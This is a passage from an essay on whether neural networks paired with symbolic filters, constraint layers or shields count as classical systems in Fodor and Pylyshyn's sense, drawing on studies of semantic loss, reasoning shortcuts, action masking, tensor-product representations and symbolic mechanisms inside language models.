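Another argument for counting the filter as part of the thinking system is that human minds may have something similar. Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) distinguishes an intuitive processor, which accounts for most skilled behaviour, from a conscious rule interpreter, which follows explicit instructions as a beginner does. The network might correspond to the intuitive processor and the filter to the rule interpreter.

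However, Smolensky gave a connectionist account of both. His *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation* (1987) set out to explain conscious rule-following itself as connectionist processing. His rule interpreter is a process within the network, not a separate program at its edge, so his distinction offers little support for the idea that attaching a filter makes a network classical.

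A more common comparison is with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, methodical System 2. According to Communications of the ACM, people often liken neural networks to System 1 and symbolic methods to System 2. Kambhampati and colleagues call the language model a "pseudo System 1", and Belle and Marcus report that Google DeepMind describes AlphaGeometry, its system for geometry problems, in similar terms.

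On theories of this kind, deliberate reasoning can check an intuitive answer. If a shop cuts the price of a $100 coat by 20% and later raises it by 20%, a shopper may assume that the coat costs $100 again, then calculate that the price fell to $80 and rose to $96. If that calculation is part of the shopper's thinking, the filter would seem to be part of the car's thinking too.

One reply is that the shopper checks her answer with her own concepts. She uses the same ideas of price and percentage in the calculation as in her first guess, so she can understand her mistake, which was to overlook that the second 20% is taken from a smaller amount. In the driving system, the filter has a variable for "green" and the network has some pattern of activity for green lights, but after a final veto the network receives no information about the error.

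This difference isn't absolute. A pupil may check her sums by a rule she has memorised but doesn't understand, which makes her rather like a filtered network. A network can also help create the critics that check its output. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) reports that GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI language model, could write the code for planning critics, and that with minor corrections these worked as well as the existing ones. Such a critic presumably draws on something the model has learned, though the finished code runs without the model.

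Another reply is that human thought is systematic before any checking takes place. The shopper can understand both the question about a cut followed by a rise and the one about a rise followed by a cut, even if she never checks her answers or gets both wrong. Fodor and Pylyshyn also attribute systematicity to animals, which presumably don't test their choices against explicit rules. If they are right, checking answers can't explain systematicity. People check thoughts that are already systematic, whereas engineers may attach a filter to a network that can represent that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John.

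Deliberate reasoning can also produce new answers. The shopper can work out a price she had no intuition about and then use it to plan her budget, which makes her much more like a system that stores its conclusions. Checking can also change a person's intuitions. After enough sales, the shopper may no longer be tempted to answer $100. A filter can have a similar effect on a network only if the network learns from it, as it can when engineers include the rules in its training.

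## Does training under constraints change what the network represents?

A rule can change a network's weights only if engineers apply it during training. A filter added to a finished network may greatly change the system's behaviour, but it leaves the network the same. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) tested a safety filter on robots whose networks had learned movements from demonstrations. Without the filter, the robots were in an unsafe state 56% of the time and broke the safety constraints in every run. With it, they never broke the constraints, and they completed about 80% of their tasks either way. Both conditions used the same networks, so the improvement in safety came entirely from the filter.

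Engineers can bring a rule into training by penalising the network for breaking it, or by leaving a filter in place while the network learns. Both methods affect the weights, but they push the network in opposite directions compared with ordinary training.

### Semantic loss

Training normally reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) adds a second number that measures how far the outputs are from obeying a rule. This semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability that the network gives to combinations of outputs that obey the rule. It is zero when that probability is one, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Engineers multiply the semantic loss by a weight they choose and add it to the ordinary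 loss. After training, they no longer need the semantic loss, and nothing enforces the rule.

In the driving example, with probabilities of 0.9 for green, 0.8 for clear and 0.6 for forward, the permitted combinations have a total probability of 0.712, so the semantic loss is −ln 0.712, or about 0.34. Training reduces the loss by following its slope downward, where the slope is the rate at which the loss changes as each probability rises.

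| Output | Probability | Slope of the semantic loss | Change that reduces the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.6 | −(0.9 × 0.8)/0.712 ≈ −1.01 | Raise it |
| Green | 0.9 | (0.8 × 0.4)/0.712 ≈ +0.45 | Lower it |
| Clear | 0.8 | (0.9 × 0.4)/0.712 ≈ +0.51 | Lower it |

The network can therefore reduce the loss by raising the probability of forward or by lowering the probabilities of green and clear. A small gradient step might change forward from 0.6 to 0.7, green from 0.9 to 0.86 and clear from 0.8 to 0.75, which would lower the loss to 0.21. The rule doesn't determine which of these changes is right, and a network that never reported a green light would have a semantic loss of zero.

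If someone has labelled the light in this image as green, the ordinary loss pulls the probability of green back up. But semantic loss is attractive partly because networks can also learn from unlabelled examples, where training relies on the rule alone. How much each output changes then depends on the network's confidence. An output's probability usually comes from a score that a logistic function squeezes into the range from 0 to 1, and this function is flattest near the ends, where the network is most confident. Measured on the scores, the pull on forward is six times the pull on green and three times the pull on clear. If the network had been unsure about the light and fairly sure that the car should wait, the rule would mainly have changed its report of the light.

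Semantic loss can change a network considerably. Xu and colleagues trained small networks to find the shortest path across a 4 × 4 grid with some connections missing. Compared with ordinary training, semantic loss raised the share of outputs that were valid paths from 7% to 70%, and the share of exactly correct answers from 6% to 29%. When the networks had to predict how people would rank four kinds of sushi, it raised the share of valid rankings from 3% to 55%. The networks were tested without a filter, so these gains must come from the weights. But many outputs still broke the rules, and the networks got slightly fewer individual labels right than with ordinary training.

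It is less clear that a network could learn the rule's logical structure this way. Xu and colleagues prove that logically equivalent formulas always have the same semantic loss. "If green and clear, then forward" and "if green and not forward, then not clear" therefore train the network identically, as does a list of the seven permitted combinations. Engineers don't have to worry about how they write the rule, but the formula's structure also has no influence on the network. A designer can at least use the labels on Fodor and Pylyshyn's diagrams to wire a machine, whereas with semantic loss the formula affects the wiring only through the combinations it permits. The network might still develop structured representations, but the loss doesn't favour a structured solution over an unstructured one.

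### Learning with the filter in place

A semantic probabilistic layer, which removes the forbidden combinations and rescales the rest, affects training differently. Suppose the correct label for the image is "green, clear, forward", and the network gives it a probability of 0.432. The ordinary loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. If the layer is used during training, the loss is the negative logarithm of the rescaled probability instead.

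| Training method | Loss | Slope for forward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −ln 0.432 ≈ 0.84 | −1.67 |
| Ordinary plus semantic loss (with a weight of 1) | 0.84 + 0.34 = 1.18 | −2.68 |
| With the layer in place | −ln (0.432/0.712) ≈ 0.50 | −0.66 |

Semantic loss adds 0.34, and the layer subtracts the same 0.34. The two amounts are always equal, because the layer divides by the probability of obeying the rule, and semantic loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. So semantic loss strengthens the training against the forbidden combination, while the layer weakens it. The layer removes that combination anyway, so the network isn't penalized for giving it some probability.

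A network trained with a constraint layer can still learn a rule from its training examples, if the examples obey it. Bortolotti and colleagues had a language model write the rule for predicting paths on Warcraft maps, and its formula permitted 1.75 times as many outputs as the correct one. A network trained under this looser rule scored 0.84 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 0.87 under the correct rule. The researchers suggest that networks can compensate for a loose rule by learning to give the wrongly permitted outputs a low probability.

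### Reasoning shortcuts

A network that satisfies the driving rule by detecting fewer green lights is a simple case of a reasoning shortcut, in which a network satisfies the rules, and often gets the right answer, while giving the symbols unintended meanings. Marra and colleagues discuss a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Its network may learn to represent pedestrians as red lights, since both lead to the same decision, and the car will still stop whenever it should. But if engineers reuse these symbols in an ambulance, which may cross red lights but must stop for pedestrians, the ambulance will treat a pedestrian as a red light it can ignore.

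In another of their examples, a network receives three images of handwritten digits and has to label them so that the first two add up to the third. It gets no other information about which digit is which. The network can satisfy the rule by labelling every image 0, because 0 + 0 = 0, even if it can't tell a 3 from a 7.

A filter can't catch such shortcuts, since the outputs don't break any rule. More rules might help if they left only one meaning for each symbol. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026), Takemura, Inoue and Nishino study when this happens. They treat the question as a puzzle in which each of the network's outputs needs a label and the rules limit which labels can go together. A solver then looks for every assignment that satisfies the rules. If it finds only the intended one, there are no shortcuts.

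Suppose a network has four outputs, which respond to images of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The labels of the first and last outputs must add up to 3, and so must the labels of the middle two. The intended labels are 0, 1, 2, 3, but 0, 2, 1, 3 and 3, 1, 2, 0 also satisfy these rules. Even if each label can be used only once, there are eight solutions, and seven of them are shortcuts that satisfy the rules without matching the intended labels.

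Takemura and colleagues prove that when each output has its own label, excluding shortcuts requires that no two labels can trade places, but that this is not sufficient. Suppose there are three outputs, and each label has to be one higher than the label before it, with 0 following 2. The intended labels are 0, 1, 2. Swapping any two of them breaks a rule, but 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 both satisfy all the rules.

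Stronger rules can exclude more unintended solutions. One task uses the digits from 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. If outputs may share a label, the outputs for 2, 3 and 4 could be labeled 3, 2, 3 or 4, 1, 2 and still satisfy the sums. Requiring a different label for each output leaves only the intended solution.

Takemura and colleagues applied their method to eight benchmark tasks, all of which had shortcuts when outputs could share labels. Requiring different labels removed the shortcuts from two arithmetic tasks and left one shortcut in each of two others. Two tasks about the properties of shapes still had 3,455 and 5,759 shortcuts, and both driving tasks had at least 10,000, where the solver stopped counting. For the shape and driving tasks, they used only a few artificial examples, so the full training data might exclude many of these shortcuts.

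One remedy is to fix the meaning of some outputs in advance. In the four-digit puzzle, fixing the second label as 1 leaves two solutions, and fixing the first as 0 leaves only the intended one. Two methods of choosing which labels to fix were compared on the benchmark tasks. One repeatedly finds a shortcut and fixes a label it gets wrong, and the other picks labels at random. Between them, the methods solved seven of the eight tasks, failing only on one of the two driving tasks. On the other driving task, the successful method fixed all 21 labels, so the rules played no part in giving the symbols their meaning. A better choice of labels might have needed fewer, but finding the smallest sufficient set is computationally hard in general.

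These results concern the meanings that rules permit, which may differ from the meanings networks learn. The intended meaning might be easier for a network to learn than most of the 10,000 alternatives. Representing pedestrians as red lights, for example, means grouping things that look quite different. Still, if a network learns the intended meaning on one of the driving tasks, something besides the rules must be responsible. Marra and colleagues mention other ways to encourage this, such as training the network on examples in which people have labelled the intermediate symbols, or letting users correct these symbols.

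### Removing the filter

Engineers can also train a network with a filter, remove the filter, and see whether the network still follows the rule. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) did this with agents that gather resources in a simple strategy game. At each step, the agent picks a square on the map and gives an order to the unit there. Usually only two squares contain a unit it can command, so a random pick on the largest map, which has 576 squares, is valid about 0.3% of the time. During training, a mask removed the invalid squares, much as constrained decoding removes tokens. They then tested the agents without the mask, in games of at most 200 steps.

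| Map | Score with the mask | Score without it | Invalid picks per game without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 |

On the three larger maps, most of the agents' picks were invalid. The mask's effect on learning helps explain this. Suppose an agent has four equally likely actions, picks one and receives a reward. Training then raises that action's score by 0.75 units and lowers the other three by 0.25 each. If a mask removes one of the other three, the chosen action's score rises by 0.67, the scores of the two remaining permitted actions fall by 0.33 each, and the masked action's score doesn't change. So the network gets no direct training against masked actions. Similarly, a network under a constraint layer gets less training against forbidden combinations.

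The agents still did much better than chance. Assuming the games on the largest map lasted the full 200 steps, about a quarter of the picks were valid. The agents had apparently learned which units were useful, but not that picking other squares was invalid.

Huang and Ontañón also trained agents without a mask and penalised them for invalid picks. On the 16 × 16 map, these agents learned to avoid almost all invalid picks, but they did not learn to play the game and scored at most 1 point.

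Agents can come to depend on a shield in a similar way. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) describes agents as "overly reliant" on a shield that engineers suddenly switch off. It recommends applying the shield less and less often during training, so that the agent gradually experiences the bad results of actions the shield used to block.

Much of the recent work keeps the filter after training, so the network has less need to learn the rule. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that if a filter prevents every violation and otherwise interferes as little as possible, the network can be trained without regard to safety and the whole system can still achieve the best safe performance. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a shielded agent can learn its task without having to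 discover by trial and error how to avoid an adversary. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots learn to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing actions that it won't override. They learn something about the filter this way, but the researchers consider it critical to use the same filter after training.

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) try to make the filter unnecessary. They warn that a network trained only with a filter "may never internalize the constraint". Their method corrects unsafe movements during training and also adjusts the reward according to the movement the network proposed, so the network learns to propose safe ones. A humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. Yang and colleagues conclude that the network has internalised the constraint, but their evidence is that the robot behaves safely. The constraint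 is also a numerical condition on the robot's position and movement, so it has little logical structure to internalise.

The evidence on removing filters is limited. The clearest numbers come from a study of one simple game, with four training runs per map, and Yang and colleagues' success depended on a reward as well as a filter. Networks probably learn a rule better from penalties than from a filter alone, but the experiments measure behaviour and don't establish how a network represents a rule it has learned.

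### Testing for an internalised rule

A network that has internalised a rule should still follow it when the filter is removed. But a network that has only memorised the permitted outputs could also pass this test, so researchers would have to test it on new combinations too.

Suppose engineers train the family-history network with a semantic loss for the rule that parents are older than their children, but apply the loss only to Ann, Bob and Cal. They also train the network to recognise statements about Dee's age and statements about her children, but never show it both in the same story. They then give it a story that says only that Dee is Ann's parent. If the network reports, without a filter, that Dee is older than Ann, and draws the same kind of conclusion about other new people, it has probably learned something more general than separate rules about Ann, Bob and Cal.

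Marra and colleagues cite encouraging results on transfer. Systems whose neural and symbolic parts were trained together on adding short numbers did better on longer numbers than purely neural systems did. They cite a similar result for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with extra disks. But since these systems also had symbolic parts, their success doesn't show that the network alone had learned the rules.

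Fodor and Pylyshyn also require a representation's structure to cause what the system does. To test this, researchers would have to intervene inside the network. They could show it a red light and a clear road, which makes the car wait, and then replace its activity pattern for a red light with its pattern for a green one. If the network has internalised the driving rule, the car should now go. If the road is blocked, the same change shouldn't force the car to go, because the rule then permits it to wait. Interventions could also expose shortcuts, such as representing pedestrians as red lights. In that case, removing the network's "red light" pattern should make the car stop braking for pedestrians.

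A network could pass these tests with a special connection for this one rule, like the link between the "A&B" and "A" nodes in Fodor and Pylyshyn's example. To show that "green" is a constituent, researchers would have to find the same pattern in the network's representations of many different scenes and get the predicted effect each time they moved it from one representation to another. To show that the process is sensitive to structure, they would have to find one mechanism that handles both this rule and others of the same form, such as (wet ∧ dark) ⇒ slow. If a network passed all these tests, there would be a strong case for calling it classical, even if it had learned the rules from examples alone.

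## Is the network behind the filter without symbolic structure?

Whether a neural network has symbolic structure is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between networks. The driving and story-reading networks had no obvious structure inside them, but this doesn't show that all networks lack it, so a filtered network isn't necessarily a symbolic checker attached to something unsymbolic. Any structured representations a network has were there before engineers attached the filter and would remain if they removed it, and the filter doesn't supply them to a network that has none. The filter therefore doesn't make the network's own cognition classical, though a network with structured representations might be classical without it.

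### Roles and fillers

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main example is a network with one node for each concept or sentence. Connectionists replied that a pattern spread over many units can have structure that a single node can't. But simply adding patterns together isn't enough. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would then have the same pattern.

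Smolensky's solution, published in 1990, is the tensor-product representation. It treats a structure as a set of fillers, each with a role. In "John loves the girl", John fills the role of lover and the girl fills the role of loved. Every filler and role has its own list of numbers. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies each number in the filler's list by each number in the role's, which gives a grid, and then adds up the grids for all the pairs.

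Suppose John is (1, 2), the girl is (3, 1), the lover role is (1, 1) and the loved role is (1, −1). This example leaves out the verb, which would need its own role and longer lists. John as lover gives a grid with 1, 1 in the top row and 2, 2 in the bottom row. The girl as loved gives a grid with 3, −3 in the top row and 1, −1 in the bottom row. The first line of the table shows the sum of the two grids, and the second shows the sum when John and the girl trade roles.

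| Sentence | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John loves the girl | 4 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| The girl loves John | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The two sentences have the same fillers but different grids, and a simple calculation on each grid recovers who loves whom. To find the lover in the first sentence, one multiplies the numbers in each row by the matching numbers for the lover role, adds the results and halves the total. The top row gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the bottom row gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which together are the list for John. McCoy and colleagues note that recovery is exact as long as the role lists are linearly independent, that is, no role is a weighted sum of the others.

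The method also allows nesting, because a finished pattern can be a filler in a larger one. In *Language of Thought*, Aydede builds "John loves Mary" by combining "loves" and "Mary" into a predicate, then binding the predicate to its own role and adding John. The whole sentence can then become the left half of "John loves Mary and Mike hates John".

### Do the parts have to be there?

None of the four numbers for "John loves the girl" belongs to John alone. The 4, for example, is 1 from John plus 3 from the girl. Fodor and McLaughlin base their objection to Smolensky on this. By their definition, one expression is a classical constituent of another only if it is present whenever the other is. Anyone who writes "A&B" on a tape also writes "A", but the grid contains no separate John. Constituents that aren't present can't cause anything, so Fodor and McLaughlin conclude that the network's processes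 can't be sensitive to them. They say Smolensky's patterns at most represent structure without having it, just as a catalogue number can identify a tall building without being tall.

A connectionist could reply that a network can always extract the representation of John from the pattern and then operate on it. But Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, grants that a network that always did this would just be implementing classical symbol processing, so he built one that operates on the pattern without extracting its parts first.

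Chalmers used two networks. The first, of a type designed by the computer scientist Jordan Pollack, learned to compress sentences. It receives three words, each as a pattern over 13 units, passes them through a middle layer of only 13 units, and has to reproduce all three as output. Once it can do this, the 13 activations in the middle layer are a compressed version of the three words, and the network can use them as one of its three inputs when it encodes a longer sentence. Five choices each of subject, verb and object gave 125 active sentences like "John loves Michael" and 125 passive ones like "Michael is loved by John". The network learned to encode and decode all 250.

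The second network learned to turn the 13 numbers for an active sentence into the 13 numbers for its passive version, without unpacking the sentence into words. Chalmers trained it on 75 pairs of sentences and tested it on the other 50 active sentences. In all 50 cases its output decoded to the correct passive sentence, and a network trained in the reverse direction did equally well. Chalmers argues that a network that had only memorised the 75 pairs would have done no better than chance on the new ones. He doesn't present the network as a model of how people learn, since nobody needs to encounter more than half of all possible sentences to master the passive.

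The grids for John and the girl show how an operation like this is possible. The two sentences differ only in the signs of the numbers on the right. Changing those signs swaps the lover and the loved for any two people, without having to recover John's (1, 2). The operation depends on the sentence's structure, not its content, even though neither constituent is present as a separate piece.

Fodor and McLaughlin had another reply, that such a network is merely possible, whereas the systematicity of minds is a law. Chalmers answers that a brain could also have been wired so as not to be systematic. He thinks the relevant question is whether a mind that develops under normal conditions will be systematic, and he admits that connectionists had no account of development that would show this.

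The philosopher Tim van Gelder agreed with Fodor and McLaughlin that classical constituents must be literally present, but he thought networks could do without them. He distinguished concatenative structure, in which the symbols for the parts are part of the symbol for the whole, from functional structure, in which reliable processes build the whole from its parts and recover the parts from it. According to van Gelder, networks with functional structure have compositional representations but no language of thought.

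Aydede thinks both sides are wrong about what a language of thought requires, because Fodor and Pylyshyn's two conditions don't specify how a system has to satisfy them. He argues that a logical language is abstract and can have many notations. It needs an operation that makes a conjunction out of any two sentences and lets us recover those sentences, in order, from the conjunction. Writing the sentences on either side of "&" is one such operation, and arithmetic could provide another. If A is 1 and B is 3, we could write "A and B" as 2¹ × 3³, or 54, and "B and A" as 2³ × 3¹, or 24. Neither 54 nor 24 contains a 1 or a 3, but we can recover A and B from either by dividing repeatedly by 2 and 3. On this view, a network that met both conditions would have a language of thought in an unusual notation. Aydede left open whether any network did, since in 1997 nobody had shown that fully structure-sensitive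 processing was possible without explicit constituents.

Aydede's view seems more plausible. If the lover role had been (1, 0) and the loved role (0, 1), John's numbers would have filled the left column of the grid and the girl's numbers the right, so both constituents would have been literally present. The two versions carry the same information, and a single layer of ordinary connections can convert one into the other. It would be odd if a network thought classically with one version but not with the other. Still, Fodor and Pylyshyn described a constituent as literally part of the larger representation, so functional constituents meet their first condition only on a looser reading than Fodor accepted.

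### Lake and Baroni's network

On either reading, a network with structured representations should be able to combine familiar parts in new ways. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a standard transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to do this. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, they claimed to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

They trained the network on many tiny artificial languages. Each had four nonsense words for coloured discs and three for operations on them, such as repeating a colour three times. For each language, the network received a few translated examples and an untranslated query, all in one input, and had to output the right sequence of discs. The words' meanings changed from one language to the next, so the network had to work them out from the examples. In the tests, the examples showed one colour word only by itself, and the query combined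 it with the operations.

Goodale and Mascarenhas retested the version that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. The operations in the test language work like the English words "thrice", "surround" and "after". "Red surround blue" means red, blue, red, and "after" puts what follows it first. So "red surround blue after blue thrice" means blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red.

When blue was the new colour word, the network could translate "blue surround blue after blue thrice", but in many of the same languages it failed if the first "blue" was changed to "red". Across all the ways of assigning words to meanings, it translated queries of the second kind correctly only 46% of the time. Accuracy ranged from 62% when green was the new colour to 16% when yellow was. At Lake's suggestion, Goodale and Mascarenhas also shuffled the order of the examples, which raised the overall figure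 to 64%. (Accepting answers that group the words differently raises the two totals to 70% and 86%.) Neither which colour is new nor the order of the examples should matter to a system that follows the rules.

Goodale and Mascarenhas had found the query with "red" by generating random queries in the test language, and examined it closely because it was so similar to one of Lake and Baroni's own. Of 100 random queries, the network solved 51 under every assignment of words to meanings, 24 under some assignments and 25 under none. It also had trouble with new operations. In training it had seen operations that repeat a disc two to eight times, and it couldn't learn to repeat one once or nine times. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any operations of length four, it couldn't reliably learn to repeat a disc four times either.

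Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, question how new the original tests were. Apart from the choice of words and colours, 179 of the 200 test languages used a combination of operations that had already appeared in the 100,000 training languages. The network could therefore have memorised these combinations and learned only to match them with the right words. Even so, it got only 41%, 52% and 54% of the answers right on its three worst languages. In the worst one, it tended to treat the word for "twice" as "thrice". The only example of "twice" also contained "thrice", but a careful reader could have worked out the difference.

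Lake defends such networks more broadly in a paper with Griffiths and colleagues. They accept that a "compositionality gap" remains between networks and people, but say it is smaller than ever. They also stress that people don't apply rules perfectly, and that networks trained in this way match the variety of human answers better than purely symbolic models do. Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge that nobody has given their new queries to people. Still, it is hard to imagine a person who could learn to repeat a disc eight times but couldn't learn to repeat it once.

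These failures are evidence against only one small network, trained in a particular way. Even a perfect score wouldn't have shown that the network had constituents. Other researchers have therefore looked directly for structure inside networks.

### Roles and variables inside language models

A transformer contains many attention heads, components that move information from one position in a text to another. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied the heads of Llama3-70B, a language model from 2024, in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They used a simple task in which the model reads two examples of a pattern, such as "cup tree cup" and "lamp road lamp", and then an unfinished third, "fish door". The pattern here is ABA, so the answer is "fish". If the pattern were ABB, the answer would be "door". The model was right 95% of the time,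 and it couldn't rely on associations between the words because they were random.

Yang and colleagues describe a mechanism with three stages. Some heads in the early layers represent the last word of each example as an A or a B, depending on which earlier word it matches. Heads in the middle layers use these representations to predict whether the missing word is an A or a B. Later heads then find the word with that role in the unfinished example.

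To test this account, the researchers compared texts in which the same word has different roles. "Cup tree cup" and "tree cup cup" both end in "cup", but "cup" is an A in the first and a B in the second. Copying the activity of the relevant heads from one text into the other pushed the model towards the answer for the other pattern. As the researchers switched off more of the heads they had identified, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead switched off the least relevant heads in the same layers, the probability reached zero only after almost all the heads were off.

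The A and B in this mechanism aren't perfectly abstract, because the heads' activity also carries some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why language models, like people, reason better or worse about a problem's form depending on its content.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer on programs with longer chains of symbols. A program might set a to 5, b to a and c to b, then ask for the value of c, with other assignments mixed in as distractions. Answering requires following up to four steps. The transformer had no built-in memory for variables. During training, it first guessed numbers at random, then relied on a shortcut that favoured the earliest assignments, and finally developed a systematic mechanism for following the chain.

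McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, test his proposal more directly. They fit a tensor-product formula to the patterns a trained network produces, then replace those patterns with the formula's and run the rest of the network. If the network's behaviour stays the same, the formula has captured what the network uses. They report that behaviour changed little, if at all, in small networks that manipulate lists and in seven language models. They looked most closely at one of these, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, on tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and language.

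McCoy and colleagues also used the formula to edit the patterns. When they moved "clever" from the role of subject adjective to that of object adjective in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The formula also worked for new pairings of words and roles. After they had fitted it to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, it still predicted the patterns for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. This is evidence that the model represents "scientist" as a reusable part, rather than storing "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object" as separate, unconnected items.

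### When structure develops

Networks don't always develop such structure. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns, with one complete example before the unfinished one. They measured the average activity at the third word under each pattern, then subtracted the current pattern's average and added the other pattern's. If the network represents the pattern separately from the words, this should change its answer to the one the other pattern requires. They call the share of cases where this happens the flip rate.

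| What Li and Webb varied | Flip rate with less varied training | Flip rate with more varied training |
|---|---|---|
| Different training examples | Near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 or more |
| Words in the vocabulary | 0% with 50 | Close to 100% with 500 or more |
| Patterns to learn, with 100 words | 5% with two | 95% with ten |
| Words that always had the same role | Near 0% when all did | 98% when none did |

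The last row is especially important for judging a network by its outputs. If some words are always As in training and the rest are always Bs, a network doesn't need to compare words. When the third word of the example is one of the A words, the network can answer with the A word from the unfinished example. Networks that Li and Webb trained this way were almost always right on new examples of the same kind, just like those that had learned the pattern, even though the two groups differed inside.

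Li and Webb could detect the difference by reversing the roles of the words. When every word had a fixed role in training, networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed this test, but networks with a much larger vocabulary passed. Networks with vocabularies of 50 or 100 words first found a solution that didn't use the abstract pattern, but their flip rate rose sharply if training continued long after they had mastered the task.

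The type of network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling symbols, and the flip rate stayed at about 90% or higher. Even a plain network without attention heads reached 100% in all five runs, though it took about twice as long to learn the task. In a second task, a network reads input such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and has to answer "tall". Varied training again led to a mechanism that linked each name to its attribute.

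### Constituents, or something weaker?

These studies provide good evidence of functional constituents. In McCoy and colleagues' experiments, the same filler can occur in different roles, and moving it to another role has the expected effect on behaviour. This comes close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's first condition as Aydede reads it, but it doesn't satisfy Fodor and McLaughlin's definition, because "clever" is mixed into the whole pattern rather than a separate piece of it.

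There is also some evidence for the second condition, that processes depend on form. The heads in Llama treat "cup tree cup" and "lamp road lamp" alike because both have the form ABA. But the words still influence these heads to some extent, whereas a classical machine ignores content completely. The tasks are also narrow, and finding a mechanism for two three-word patterns doesn't show that the model uses anything similar when it gives medical advice or plans a journey. Li and Webb's own networks reproduced only the first of the three stages found in Llama, and then applied the pattern in a different way.

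Fodor and Pylyshyn would probably count all of this as evidence that networks can implement a classical architecture, not as a defeat. Yang and colleagues accept that their results can be seen as vindicating the claim that human thought needs some form of symbol processing, but they deny that it has to be innate. Griffiths and colleagues expect the truth to lie somewhere between the view that networks simply implement symbols and the view that networks are so different that we should give up on symbols altogether.

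Li and Webb's experiments bear on both sides of the argument about laws. The same type of network can end up with or without an abstract pattern, which is what Fodor and McLaughlin complained about. But the outcome depends in a regular way on the network's training, and this regularity is a small part of the account of development that Chalmers said was missing. If children's experience is varied enough, that variety might explain why people don't end up with the shortcut. Nobody has shown this for children, and language models learn from far more text than any child encounters.

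Whether there is symbolic structure behind a filter therefore depends on the network. The driving network has three fixed outputs, and if it is trained on only one light and one road, its training resembles Li and Webb's least varied conditions. It may well have no separate representation of roles, though this is an extrapolation from small networks on an artificial task. By contrast, suppose an airline uses a large language model to turn customers' messages into bookings, with a grammar that forces every booking into the right format. The model may represent who is flying and who is paying as different roles that the same person can fill. The grammar might check only that there are two names and a date, which doesn't require a stack. If so, the network would have more of the structure Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for than the symbolic filter does.

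## What does a filter entitle us to trust?

The airline with the booking grammar can promise that every booking will contain two names and a date, even if it doesn't know whether its model distinguishes the passenger from the person who pays. If the model mixes them up, the booking will still contain two names and a date, but the ticket will be issued to the wrong person.

### What the guarantee depends on

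The driving filter guarantees that the system never outputs "green, clear, not forward", however unusual the image. But passengers care about the road rather than the output, and a guarantee about the road needs further assumptions. If the network's symbols match what is on the road, the specification says what its authors meant, and any model of the environment is accurate, then everything the car does obeys the intended rules. (The filter's own code also has to be correct, and no output may bypass it.)

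Any of these assumptions can fail while the filter works perfectly. If the network mistakes a red light for green on a clear road, the filter can make things worse, because it rules out waiting at a green light when the road is clear. The specification also requires the car to go at a green light when an ambulance is about to cross, unless the engineers defined a clear road to exclude that case. Similarly, a burst pipe can defeat the shield for the hot-water tank.

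*Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (Bembenek and Murray, 2024) shows how to word a guarantee when the symbols might be wrong. In its main example, a network reads two handwritten digits, a and b, and a solver computes their sum, c. Since neither digit is negative, c is provably at least as large as each of them. This guarantee applies to the handwritten digits if the network reads them correctly, and otherwise only to the digits the network *perceived*.

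A system can give correct final answers even when its network gets the symbols wrong. Suppose the symbolic program reports whether two handwritten bits differ, and the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. The system will still always give the right answer. Bembenek and Murray conclude that for some symbolic programs, no amount of training or testing on final answers alone can establish that the network's symbols have their intended meanings, so someone has to check the symbols themselves.

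A conditional guarantee is only as reliable as its conditions. Suppose the network misreads the road 2% of the time, the specification fails to say what its writers meant 1% of the time, and the model of the environment is wrong 0.1% of the time. At least one of these errors then occurs at most 3.1% of the time, so the engineers can promise that the car will obey the intended rules at least 96.9% of the time. A better filter couldn't raise this figure, because the filter already works 100% of the time. Marra and colleagues note that uncertainty about perception and the environment may call for probabilistic guarantees like this one, and they regard the question of when guarantees about components extend to a whole system as an open research problem.

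### Replacing the network with coin tosses

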